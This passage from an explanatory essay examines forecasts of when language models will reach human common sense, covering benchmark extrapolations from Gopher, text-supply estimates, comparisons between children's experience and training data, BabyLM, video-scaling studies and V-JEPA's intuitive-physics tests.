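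| Test | Points per tenfold increase | Published forecast (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 14.2 | 1.4 trillion |
| PIQA | 4.8 | 102 trillion |
| WinoGrande | 5.7 | over 2,000 trillion |
| Social IQa | 2.1 | over 10¹⁸ |

The same calculation reproduces the forecasts for PIQA and WinoGrande. For Social IQa it gives about 10²⁷, which is consistent with "over 10¹⁸" but about nine orders of magnitude higher. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that ever larger models might not reach human performance in the near future. They suggested images, grounding and physical embodiment as better routes.

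### What a small change in slope does

Small changes in the slope greatly change this kind of forecast, because the slope is in the denominator of an exponent. On Social IQa, Gopher scored 33.8 points below people. Closing that gap takes 16 tenfold increases in model size if each adds 2.1 points, but 13.5 if each adds 2.5. That difference of 0.4 points, which few people would notice in a slope on a graph, makes the required model nearly 400 times smaller.

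The study's own data contain a larger change. When the researchers put 64 worked examples in the prompt before each Social IQa question, Gopher's score rose from 50.2% to 57.5%, while the smallest model's fell slightly. The slope more than doubled, to 4.7. Fitting a line the same way gives about 5 × 10¹⁶ parameters instead of 10²⁷, an estimate tens of billions of times smaller, even though the models were the same.

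HellaSwag has the opposite problem, because its points don't lie on a straight line. The fitted line puts Gopher at about 85%, nearly 6 points above its real score. Between the two largest models, the score rose only 6 points per tenfold increase in parameters, less than half the average slope. A line through those two points reaches 95% at about 120 trillion parameters, compared with 1.4 trillion for the fitted line. Neither line is obviously right. Scores also depend on the prompt and scoring formula, and for a model with 7 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations gave HellaSwag results almost 20 points apart.

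Such a curve can help forecast the effect of the next tenfold increase in text, and perhaps the one after that. Extrapolating further mostly amplifies small errors.

### The forecast and the later scores

AI reached human-level scores on HellaSwag within five years. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports that the model Jev scored 95.5% (95% confidence interval 95.1% to 95.9%), just above the human baseline of 95%. This result can't confirm the figure of 1.4 trillion parameters, because that would take a model of that size trained the way Gopher was. Gopher's developers also removed documents that overlapped heavily with the tests, but a later model's training data may include some of HellaSwag's questions, which have been public since 2019.

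Jev scored 91.4% on WinoGrande (interval 89.9% to 93.0%), closing almost nine tenths of the gap that Gopher left. The fitted line would require about 800 trillion parameters for that score, far more than any known model has. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4, which saw some examples first, and 83.7% for Gemma 2, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. Gemma is a better comparison because its size is known. The line predicts 66% for a model of that size and would require about 37 trillion parameters for Gemma's score, more than a thousand times what it has. Test procedures differ between laboratories, but the choices that Hoffmann and colleagues varied changed WinoGrande scores by only 2.3 points.

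The remaining gap between AI and human scores on WinoGrande may disappear if AI is compared with individual people. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) set its human baseline of 94% by taking the majority answer of three people to each question. If each person is right with probability *p* and errs independently, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which equals 0.94 when *p* is about 0.85. People tend to get the same questions wrong, so the individual average is probably somewhat higher than 85%. Even so, it is quite possible that GPT-4 had overtaken the typical person by 2023.

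PIQA scores have risen less, at least among small models. In October 2026, *Think Twice* (2026) used a single procedure to compare open models before any instruction training, most with between 4 and 12 billion parameters. They scored 76% to 82% on PIQA and 61% to 71% on WinoGrande. The best of them match Gopher with less than a twentieth of its parameters, but they are no closer to human scores than Gopher was. Comparable scores for the largest recent models are scarce. Some researchers have switched to *Global PIQA* (2025), a version in more than 100 languages, and have tested 146 models on it, including GPT-5.4.

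Social IQa had the most pessimistic forecast, and recent scores on it are also scarce. Evidence from a different measure suggests that forecast was too pessimistic. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), GPT-4.5 came closer to a group's average judgment of everyday social norms than any of the 555 people in the group. The comparison favors the model, because each person's ratings contain personal quirks that disappear in an average. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a need for 10¹⁸ parameters. Part of the difficulty may come from the Social IQa test itself. In one question, a woman sets fire to some trash on a farm, and the official answer is that she will be upset because the fire has got out of control, which the story never mentions.

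The forecast did badly on WinoGrande and, as far as anyone can tell, reasonably well on HellaSwag. Its accuracy on the other two tests is still unsettled. No one has properly tested its narrower claim, that enlarging Gopher wouldn't be a practical way to reach the human level on most of these tests, because developers stopped building models that way.

### What the line held fixed

Hoffmann and colleagues varied the number of parameters and kept the training text the same. This isolated the effect of model size, but the results are a poor basis for forecasting because Gopher could have learned much more from text than it did. Its text collection held a little over 2 trillion tokens, so even training on all of it would have meant about 7 tokens per parameter. Villalobos and colleagues take 20 tokens per parameter as the best ratio for a given amount of computing, and the smallest version of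 Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, was trained on nearly 1,900.

The forecast also excluded further training because the researchers wanted to know what a model learns from ordinary text. UNICORN, a model with only 11 billion parameters, had already been trained on six collections of common-sense questions and scored 91.2% on WinoGrande. Kocijan and colleagues doubt that this score shows common sense, which is reasonable because the model had been trained on the same kind of question. The doubt applies less to GPT-4, which was given only a few examples in the prompt.

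Two later changes, instruction training and writing out reasoning before the answer, are harder to graph. Gopher had neither and could only assign a probability to each ready-made answer. The published scores don't show how much each change contributed to the improvement. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 2.5 a year, or about a hundredfold in five years. A line fitted to models of a single generation can't account for gains from better methods.

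Supplying models with everyday facts made almost no difference to their scores on Social IQa. To counteract reporting bias, Hoffmann and colleagues took statements from three collections of everyday knowledge and added the best-matching one to each answer. For models with up to 7 billion parameters, the most helpful collection changed the score by between −0.2 and +0.6 points. Either the added statements were irrelevant to the questions, or missing facts were not what held the models back.

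### Counting practice questions

WinoGrande also includes an extrapolation, based on the number of training questions instead of parameters. Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on sets of training questions of different sizes and tested it on questions it hadn't seen.

| Practice questions | Accuracy (%) | Gain from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 50.4 | – |
| 640 | 58.6 | 8.2 |
| 2,558 | 67.6 | 9.0 |
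| 10,234 | 74.7 | 7.1 |
| 40,938 | 79.1 | 4.4 |

From this curve they estimated that the models of the time would need over 118,000 questions to reach the human level. That estimate looks far too low. Each row of the table has four times as many questions as the one before, and the gains are shrinking. If each further quadrupling kept adding 4.4 points, reaching 94% would take about 4.5 million questions. A figure near 118,000 is possible only if accuracy rises in a straight line with the number of questions, which it doesn't in the table. A straight line through the last two rows reaches 94% at about 145,000 questions.

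The kind of question also mattered more than the number, which a learning curve can't show because it measures only the effect of adding more of the same data. Sakaguchi and colleagues had filtered their collection with a program that discarded problems whose answers a simple classifier could guess from statistical patterns. One discarded problem concerned a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because it found "them" exciting. A model can solve that by matching "exciting" with "loved", since both words are positive. Trained only on the 9,248 questions that passed the filter, RoBERTa did no better than chance, but with 10,234 questions from the whole collection, it reached 74.7%.

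Nobody seems to have settled the matter by writing the extra questions. Larger models with more pretraining made them unnecessary.

### Words for seeing and words for moving

Multiple-choice tests may miss knowledge that people get through their senses and muscles. Psychologists study this knowledge by asking people to rate how strongly a word relates to color, taste, movement and so on. Chlapanis and colleagues gave 21 language models an existing task of this kind, with 751 English nouns and 14 dimensions. For each noun, the models rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with "I relate this word to" color, emotion, time or another dimension. The table shows how closely some models' ratings correlated with people's.

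| Model | Sensory | Motor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | −0.16 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | −0.09 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Agreement on the five sensory dimensions rises steeply with model size in all three families, but agreement on movement doesn't, and some of the most capable models do worst on it. Agreement on emotional and social content was fairly high even in small models, which fits the idea that people write more about their feelings than about how they move their bodies.

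The motor column deserves some caution because it covers only one dimension, "self-motion". It isn't obvious how the word "justice", or even "table", relates to one's own motion, and people may disagree about it too. The study's estimates of how well two groups of people would agree range from 0.62 to 0.91 across the 14 dimensions. Even the lowest estimate is far above Gemini's 0.12, so an unclear question can't fully explain Gemini's low score. For the average over all dimensions, the paper gives the human ceiling as about 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another, so the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.76, is either some way behind people or almost level with them.

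These results don't cleanly show what text alone can do, because the largest models in the study also trained on images. The smaller open models Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 are more informative because they take only text, and their sensory ratings still improved with size. Qwen3-VL, a related model that also takes images, scored 0.30 on the sensory dimensions with 8 billion parameters, compared with 0.81 for the text-only version. Images were evidently not necessary for good sensory ratings, and in this case they didn't help.

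Chlapanis and colleagues report that an earlier study by Xu and colleagues, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2025, found that language models agreed well with people's ratings on dimensions that have little to do with the senses or movement, but less well on sensory and motor ones. The newer results suggest that the sensory gap has narrowed in large models while the motor gap has not, though the two studies used different sets of ratings.

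The results so far come from asking models about a named dimension. Chlapanis and colleagues also asked them to list whatever properties came to mind for 293 abstract nouns, and sorted the answers into categories such as sensation, emotion and word association. Two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97 on how often each category comes up for each word, but no model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37. The models listed more associated words and fewer feelings than people did. Size didn't help, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma came last, below the 4-billion-parameter version. The people worked in German and the models in English translation, which may have lowered the scores a little, but a second experiment with 236 other abstract words gave almost the same result. For concrete words, the best model reached 0.53, while people exceed 0.9. As with the car wash problems, the models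 often fail to use knowledge that they show when asked directly.

A model that matches people's ratings may also still lack common sense. It can rate "hammer" as closely related to movement without being able to estimate how hard to hit a nail.

### How much text is left

The supply of text limits any plan to close the remaining gaps with more of it. In June 2024, Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

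Villalobos and colleagues estimated the supply of training text for Epoch AI, starting from the size of Google's index. The index holds about 250 billion pages, each with 7,000 bytes of plain text. At four bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which allows for uncertainty in each figure, gives 510 trillion. They judged 10% to 40% of this good enough to use, then multiplied that amount by up to five because models can benefit from training on the same text several times.

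The largest training sets in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, a set of 10 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion in just under four years. The full model gives a median date of 2028 for when the text runs out, with a range of 2026 to 2032, or about a year earlier if developers keep training small models on far more text than the efficient ratio calls for. Fortune (2024) reported that the same group had earlier expected good text to run out by 2026, and chose a later date partly because developers had learned to reuse data.

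This extrapolation is much more reliable than the one for parameters. If the stock of text were three times as large as Epoch AI estimates, demand growing 2.4 times a year would use up the difference in about 15 months. The date would be badly wrong mainly if developers stopped enlarging their training sets at the old rate, either because computing power became scarce or because they found a better use for it.

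There is also too little usable public text to train a model as large as Hoffmann and colleagues estimated. Their figure for PIQA is 102 trillion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model of that size would need about 2,000 trillion tokens, nearly seven times all the usable public text.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private text from social media platforms and messaging apps could bring the total to about 3,000 trillion tokens before filtering, but that this would delay the shortage by only a year and a half. It would also mean training on people's private messages. Paying people to write new text is impractical at this scale. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

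The more serious reply is synthetic data, text that models generate for other models to learn from. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or more than 36 trillion a year, so quantity is no obstacle. The results so far depend on whether a program can check the output. Training on synthetic data has worked well in mathematics, programming and games, where programs can do this, but they mostly can't check ordinary language. Models that train repeatedly on their own output tend to become more uniform and less realistic, although mixing in human text reduces the damage. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) also objects that nobody can verify the quality of open-ended synthetic text and that it lacks the variety of human language.

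The case for using model-written text to teach common sense is mixed. A model can write out obvious facts that people leave unsaid, such as that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there, and training on such sentences could offset some of the reporting bias in human text. A model could also generate unlimited exercises in noticing unstated conditions, a skill current models lack. But it can only write out what it has already learned. If large models still have a poor sense of which words involve bodily movement after training on trillions of tokens, the text they generate probably won't teach it.

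## How does a child's experience compare with a model's training data?

By the age of five, a child has heard at most about 60 million words. Llama 3 trained on about 11 trillion, some 180,000 times as many. By this count, children need far less experience than models do to acquire common sense. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta for 12 years, counts bytes instead and estimates that a four-year-old has taken in as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have from text.

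Counting only the words a child hears supports a different forecast from counting what the child sees as well. If children can learn common sense from few words, better learning methods might let models learn it from the text developers already have. But developers may need video or robots if most of a child's data comes through the eyes.

### Counting words

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank (2023) puts a rough upper limit on the speech people hear at a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five and 240 million by 20. Someone who reads two or three books a week adds more than 10 million words a year, for a total of about 400 million by 20. By contrast, children whose families and neighbors say little to them hear about 100,000 words a month.

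| Learner | Words encountered | Llama 3's words for each of the learner's |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, lower limit | 6 million | 1.8 million |
| Five-year-old, upper limit | 60 million | 180,000 |
| Keen reader aged 20 | 400 million | 28,000 |

Children at the lower limit hear a tenth as many words as those at the upper limit, but Frank points out that they too can learn the rules of a new board game. The number of words a child hears evidently doesn't determine whether the child can reason about unfamiliar situations.

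Some of the difference between children and models may come from how researchers test them. Researchers usually give children simple tasks and plenty of help, while they give models hard problems. But adults can pass most of the models' tests after encountering far fewer words than models do, so the tests can't explain the whole gap. Frank offers three other explanations, which may all be partly right: children start with evolved knowledge or abilities, they learn through all their senses, and they learn by talking with people who respond to them.

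### Giving a model a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests what current methods can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Researchers train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter track. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) compares these limits with the amount of language a person might encounter in the first 13 years of life.

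The BabyLM organizers supply text that only partly resembles what a child hears. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) lists 29 million words of conversation with young children, 26 million from children's stories and 20 million from movie subtitles. Most of the rest is simple encyclopedia articles and adult conversation.

The models learn grammar much better than they learn about the world. The table shows percentage scores from *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024). BLiMP tests grammar by checking which of two nearly identical sentences a model gives the higher probability. EWoK (Elements of World Knowledge) uses similar comparisons to test knowledge of topics such as physical properties. Guessing gives 50% on both.

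| Respondent | Words of training text | BLiMP | EWoK |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 88.6 | – |
| GPT-BERT, the winner | 100 million | 86.1 | 58.4 |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81.2 | 54.6 |
| LTG-BERT, a baseline model | 100 million | 69.2 | 51.9 |
| Flamingo, a baseline model that also saw images | 100 million | 70.9 | 52.7 |

GPT-BERT came within 2.5 points of people on grammar, but no entry scored above 58.4% on EWoK, a test of world knowledge. Many entrants had at first reported EWoK scores of 60% to 70%, but the scoring program always picked the same option when a model gave both the same probability. Most of these scores fell to between 50% and 60% once the organizers made the program break ties at random.

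Later rounds have produced similar results. EWoK scores stayed below 60% in the 2025 results that Charpentier and colleagues charted. *BabyLM Turns 4* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth round with a new multilingual track. According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), the organizers also added the English part of Global PIQA as a surprise test of common sense. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) reports an EWoK score of 50.4% for a model with 360 million parameters trained on the new 10-million-word collection.

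Some 2026 entrants are trying new network designs. In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) built a network that handles the relations between words separately from each word's features. One of their models had the highest EWoK score in the 100-million-word track at the time of writing. Small leads on this test deserve little weight, since *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes it as apparently noisier than the main BabyLM tests.

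The low EWoK scores fit the finding by Zhang and colleagues that models hardly improved at using common sense to work out what pronouns refer to before a billion words of training data. The BabyLM organizers suggest the scores may be low because the supplied text doesn't contain the knowledge that EWoK tests, or because current networks pick up patterns of language more easily than facts about the world.

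The models also lack the flexibility of a child learning a board game. Large language models can often do a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, but Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models can't do this reliably. They cite evidence that the necessary internal mechanisms develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about five to nine times as many words as Frank's keen reader has encountered by age 20.

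Even these comparisons understate how much text the models process. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, point out that most models go through the same text several times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. A model that makes ten passes over 100 million words processes a billion words in total. They also note that children process grammar much like adults by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words.

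There is little evidence so far that models learn better from text that is more like what children hear. Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from replacing written text with speech, or with speech addressed to children. Two otherwise similar models, one trained on conversations with children and the other on Wikipedia, got the same BLiMP score. These results concern grammar, so child-directed speech could still help with common sense.

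Poor sample efficiency matters to a forecaster only where data are scarce. So far, developers have made up for it by training models on thousands of times more text than anyone could read, and they can keep doing this until the text runs out. They have no comparable stock of recordings of what it is like to lift, push or drop things.

### Counting bytes

LeCun's calculation starts from the time a child has spent awake by the age of four, about 16,000 hours, and takes the optic nerves to carry about 2 million bytes a second:

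16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a talk in which he compared this with all the text on the internet, which he put at about 10¹⁴ bytes. A person would need about 400,000 years to read that much.

His figure is about right for a large training set but too low for the whole internet. At four bytes per token, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens come to 6 × 10¹³ bytes, half of what the child has seen. But the web pages that Villalobos and colleagues counted in Google's index hold about 1.75 × 10¹⁵ bytes of text, roughly 15 times the child's total.

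Yann LeCun concludes that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, because text leaves out most of how the physical world works. He calls AI systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). His company, AMI Labs, is building models that predict how the world will change after an action.

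The byte count doesn't establish this conclusion, because a byte of vision and a byte of text can differ greatly in what they teach. The sentence "The glass fell and broke" takes up 24 bytes, which is as much data as a child sees in 12 millionths of a second at LeCun's rate. Most of what anyone sees stays the same from one moment to the next. A child who stares at a wall for an hour takes in 7 billion bytes and learns almost nothing.

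A fairer comparison would count only the information left after compression. The AI researcher François Chollet has estimated that the visual system takes in less than a million bytes of actual information a second, under half of LeCun's rate. But text can be compressed too, so the result depends on which compresses more. If, for illustration, text shrinks to a quarter of its size and vision to half, the child is still ahead by more than two to one. If vision instead shrinks to a hundredth, the text holds about 20 times as much information as the child has seen.

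LeCun accepts that video is redundant, but replies that it is dense with information about how the world works. This is a good reply, because a learner can discover regularities only if they recur. For example, a cup on a table looks the same from one second to the next because objects persist, which is one of the things an infant has to learn. But this argument is about what video contains, and it would be just as strong if the child had seen a tenth as much.

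People born blind are a harder case for the byte argument. They receive none of the visual data that LeCun counts, yet they grow up knowing that a dropped glass breaks and that a car has to be at the car wash. Common sense therefore can't require vision or the optic nerve's 10¹⁴ bytes. A defender of LeCun can answer that blind children learn the same regularities through touch, hearing and movement. That may well be true, so their case doesn't show that text is sufficient.

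Test results are better evidence than byte counts. The best models on CORE-100 can usually tell whether an object is too heavy to carry, so "completely helpless" is too strong a description. The word ratings that Chlapanis and colleagues collected fit a narrower claim, that text is a poor source of knowledge about movement, but they don't show that video would be a better source.

### Three children with cameras

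Researchers can study what a learner could get from a child's visual experience using SAYCam, a collection of about 500 hours of video from cameras worn on the head by three young children. The recordings cover the ages of 6 to 32 months, usually with one session of an hour or two each week. At LeCun's rate of waking hours, they cover about 2% of what each child saw during those months. The collection isn't public, but researchers can apply for access. Some researchers have trained a model on SAYCam and tested its grasp of physics. Emin Orhan of New York University used the recordings to study a more basic ability, recognizing objects.

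In *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (2021), Orhan trained image models without labels on a total of 1,301 hours of video from SAYCam, films, and cameras worn by adults. One method trained a model to predict which five-minute stretch of video a frame came from, and the other trained it to produce matching outputs for two altered copies of the same frame.

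Orhan then trained the models further on labeled photographs from ImageNet, a collection that covers 1,000 categories of object. He used only 13 photographs per category, the same number given to two people who took the test in an earlier study. An answer counted as correct if the right category was among the model's five best guesses. Orhan took 90% as the human level, and his models reached about 43%.

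To estimate how much more video the models would need, he repeated the training with a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the video and fitted a straight line to the scores against the logarithm of the hours. Each tenfold increase in video added roughly 7 points with one method and 5 with the other. At those rates, the models would need about 900,000 years of video with the first method, about three times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, and 1.4 billion years with the second.

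### From a billion years to 20,000 hours

Two years later, *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (Orhan, 2023) lowered the estimate to 20,000 hours. Orhan used almost 5,000 hours of video, mostly from Ego4D, a collection of recordings that more than 900 people made of their daily lives. He also switched to a training method that hides 80% of each image and has the model fill in the missing parts.

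The most important change was that he varied the size of the models and the sharpness of the images as well as the amount of video. He trained 78 models and fitted their scores with a formula that multiplies three terms:

accuracy = (*a*₁ log *n* + *b*₁) × (*a*₂ log *d* + *b*₂) × (*a*₃ log *r* + *b*₃)

Here *n* is the hours of video, *d* the number of parameters and *r* the number of pixels in each image. Because the terms multiply, a larger model with sharper images gains more from each additional hour. In 2021, Orhan used fairly small models and low-resolution images, so extra video helped little. When he repeated this setup with the smallest model in the new experiment, he again estimated between a million and 100 million years.

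The table gives the results as percentages for 13 and about 26 labeled photographs per category. He tried the larger number because people have seen many of these objects before they take the test.

| Scale | Video (hours) | Parameters (billions) | With 13 photographs | With 26 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model he trained | 5,000 | 0.6 | 59.8 | 71.4 |
| Twice the scale (projected) | 10,000 | 1.3 | 71.8 | 83.1 |
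| Four times the scale (projected) | 20,000 | 2.5 | 83.5 | 93.6 |

The contrast between a billion years and 20,000 hours is partly misleading because the first figure is based on 13 photographs and the second on 26. The 2021 estimates for 26 photographs were much lower, at 6,400 years for one method and 2.3 million years for the other. With 13 photographs, the 2023 projection doesn't reach 90% at 20,000 hours, but it would at about 30,000 if it kept rising at the same rate. Even with the same number of photographs, the estimate fell by a factor of thousands or more between 2021 and 2023.

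Orhan describes 20,000 hours as 2.3 years, which assumes the learner never sleeps. At LeCun's rate of waking hours, a child reaches 20,000 hours at about age five.

This second estimate is a projection, since Orhan did not train a model at four times the scale. His formula can't hold much beyond that point. In the last column of the table, the final doubling adds 10.5 points, and another doubling at that rate would give an accuracy of 104%. He reports broadly similar results with two other formulas. The projection is less favorable for distorted images, such as sketches and silhouettes, on which people also do well. With 14 years of continuous video and 25 times the scale, it reaches 70.6%, slightly below the human average of 72.3%.

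If the projection is right, a general-purpose network can learn to recognize objects from about as much video as a young child sees. Recognizing a glass is much easier than knowing what will happen when it falls, so the result doesn't necessarily extend to common sense. It does show that it is risky to use experiments with small models to infer a limit on what models can learn from a kind of data. The same caution applies to BabyLM, whose entries are tiny by current standards, although a larger model might just memorize the 100 million words of training data.

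### What evolution supplies

Children may need less data because they don't start from nothing. Frank describes two versions of this idea. Infants may be born with a basic understanding of objects, agents and events, or evolution may have shaped the brain's wiring so that they acquire it quickly. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum says that humans are "intelligent from the start", whereas AI can start "very dumb" and become very smart.

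Some infant abilities appear very early. Brasoveanu and colleagues cite an experiment in which seven-month-olds learned a pattern such as ABA, where the first and third items match, and recognized it in new items. This shows impressive learning from few examples, but not that the ability is innate, because a seven-month-old has already been awake for well over a thousand hours.

The size of the genome limits how much information children can inherit. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can store two bits, so it holds at most about 750 million bytes. At LeCun's rate, a child takes in that much through vision in just over six minutes. Children therefore can't have inherited a large store of facts about the world, but they could have inherited a compact set of biases about what to notice and how to learn. Even a few such biases could greatly reduce the amount of experience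 they need.

Developers make similar choices for a model when they design its network and training method. Some researchers go further and liken pretraining to evolution and childhood combined, since the network starts with random parameters. If they are right, comparing the model's word count with the child's exaggerates the model's inefficiency, because the child's count leaves out the experience of earlier generations.

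Orhan argued in 2021 that those who credit experience had to show that touch, movement and the other senses contain enough information to close the gap, and that those who credit evolution had to show that building in human-like biases would make models learn faster. His later result suggests that, at least for recognizing objects, the models may instead have been too small and their images too blurred.

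### A lifetime of learning as a forecast

Forecasters have also used a human lifetime to estimate how much computing AI needs. In a draft report from 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, called this the lifetime anchor. It assumes that training a model with human-like abilities takes about as much computation as a brain performs while growing up. A common, very uncertain estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 32 years contain about 10⁹ seconds:

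10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

Forecasters turn this into a date by estimating when developers will be able to afford that much computation. By this standard, human-like AI should already exist. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the smallest version of Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, took about 7 × 10²³ operations. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, took more than 30 times the lifetime figure in 2024. Models of that generation still made common-sense errors, such as telling people who wanted to wash their car to walk to the car wash.

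The main objection to the anchor is that it counts only what happens after birth, while a child's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Cotra gave the anchor little weight for reasons like this. She also calculated an upper extreme of about 10⁴¹ operations, the computation performed by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history. The two anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the date depends almost entirely on how much of that evolutionary computation developers have to repeat.

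## What do models learn from watching video?

Models trained only on video learn some basic facts about objects, for example that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a screen. In February 2025, researchers at Meta reported that their model V-JEPA picked out the impossible event in 98% of the video pairs in one simple test. On a harder test published that June, related models did about as well as guessing. One of them had trained on 1.7 million hours of video, more than a hundred times the number of hours a four-year-old has been awake.

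### Surprise as a measurement

Infants can't answer questions about physics, so psychologists time how long they look at things. In a violation-of-expectation test, an infant sees two scenes that are the same except that something impossible happens in one. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen in both scenes but comes out the other side in only one. If infants look longer at the scene where the ball vanishes, researchers infer that they expected it to reappear. A long look could also mean that the infant prefers that scene, so experimenters usually let infants get used to similar events beforehand. Tests like these suggest that babies under a year old know that objects persist and move along continuous paths.

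The method also suits AI models, because it requires no language. If a model predicts what will happen next in a video, its prediction error can serve as a measure of surprise. Researchers show the model both videos in each pair and count how often the error is larger for the impossible one, which would be 50% of the time by guessing.

### How V-JEPA works

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied this test to V-JEPA, short for video joint embedding predictive architecture. LeCun is one of the co-authors. V-JEPA trains on unlabeled video, and for each clip the training program goes through these steps:

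1. It hides large blocks of the picture for the whole length of the clip.
2. A neural network called the encoder turns the visible part into a list of numbers, known as a representation.
3. A slowly changing copy of the encoder produces a representation of the hidden part.
4. Another network, the predictor, tries to work out the hidden part's representation from the visible part's.
5. The program adjusts the encoder and the predictor to make the error smaller.

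The error is the total difference between the two lists of numbers:

error = ‖ *p*(*f*(visible part)) − *f̄*(hidden part) ‖₁

Here *f* is the encoder, *f̄* is its slow copy, whose parameters are a running average of the encoder's, and *p* is the predictor. Without a safeguard like this, the encoder could reduce the error to zero by giving every video the same representation, which would make the predictions useless.

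To measure surprise, the researchers give the trained model the opening frames of a video and have it predict the representation of the frames that follow. They then use the same error formula to compare the prediction with the representation of the actual frames. The test is zero-shot, meaning the model gets no practice on it and never sees a video labeled "impossible".

Other video models, such as VideoMAE, train by predicting the missing pixels in a clip. If the clip shows a tree in the wind, a pixel predictor is penalized for every leaf it puts in the wrong place, even though no one could predict exactly where each leaf would be. V-JEPA can leave the leaves out of its representation, since details it can't predict only add to its error. In principle, that leaves more of its capacity for predictable things, such as the path of a ball.

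### What V-JEPA learned

Garrido and colleagues used three sets of paired videos. IntPhys consists of simple computer-generated scenes in which objects pass behind screens. GRASP is also simulated but covers more concepts, including gravity and collisions. InfLevel shows real objects filmed in a laboratory. The largest V-JEPA model scored 98% on IntPhys (95% confidence interval 95% to 99%), 66% on GRASP (64% to 68%) and 62% on InfLevel (60% to 63%). VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, was only slightly better than an untrained network. Two multimodal models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were also only slightly better when the researchers asked them in words which video was impossible.

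The untrained networks serve as a control because their parameters are random and encode no knowledge of physics. Some still scored above 50%, which shows that the videos contain clues unrelated to the concept they are supposed to test. The table gives the scores, in per cent, of a smaller V-JEPA model and untrained networks on some of the concepts.

| Test | Concept | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
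| IntPhys | Objects persist when hidden | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| IntPhys | Objects keep their shape | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| GRASP | Objects need support | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| GRASP | Objects persist when hidden | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| InfLevel | Objects persist when hidden | 72.1 | 52.5 |

Garrido and colleagues found no significant gain on three other GRASP tests, which cover whether objects keep their color, whether they can pass through each other, and how they behave when they collide. They also found none on InfLevel's tests of gravity and solidity. So the model has learned that the glass rolling off a table needs the table's support, but probably not what happens when the glass hits the floor.

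Limited memory may explain part of this, because V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time, and the gravity and solidity videos in InfLevel make sense only to a viewer who remembers an earlier event. The researchers also suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a learner may need to handle objects to understand how they interact.

The published scores are best-case figures because, for each concept and each model, the researchers chose the length of opening video that gave the highest test score. They did this for V-JEPA's competitors too, so the comparison between models is fair, but a model in practical use would not have this advantage.

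IntPhys is now too easy to be of much use. On every concept in its private test videos, V-JEPA did at least as well as people recruited online. The model and the people both did worse when the impossible event happened behind a screen.

### A hundred and twenty-eight hours

V-JEPA needed surprisingly little variety in its training data. HowTo100M, a collection of instructional videos on subjects such as cooking, contains about 15 years of footage. When Garrido and colleagues trained the model on a random 0.1% of it, or 128 hours, it still scored over 70% on every concept in IntPhys. By LeCun's estimate of a child's waking hours, a child takes in that much in about 12 days.

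But the model went through those 128 hours about 2,000 times, because the researchers kept the total amount of training fixed at the equivalent of 30 years of video. The result shows that a model can learn these concepts from few different events, but it provides little evidence about how much video a model needs to watch in total, counting repeats.
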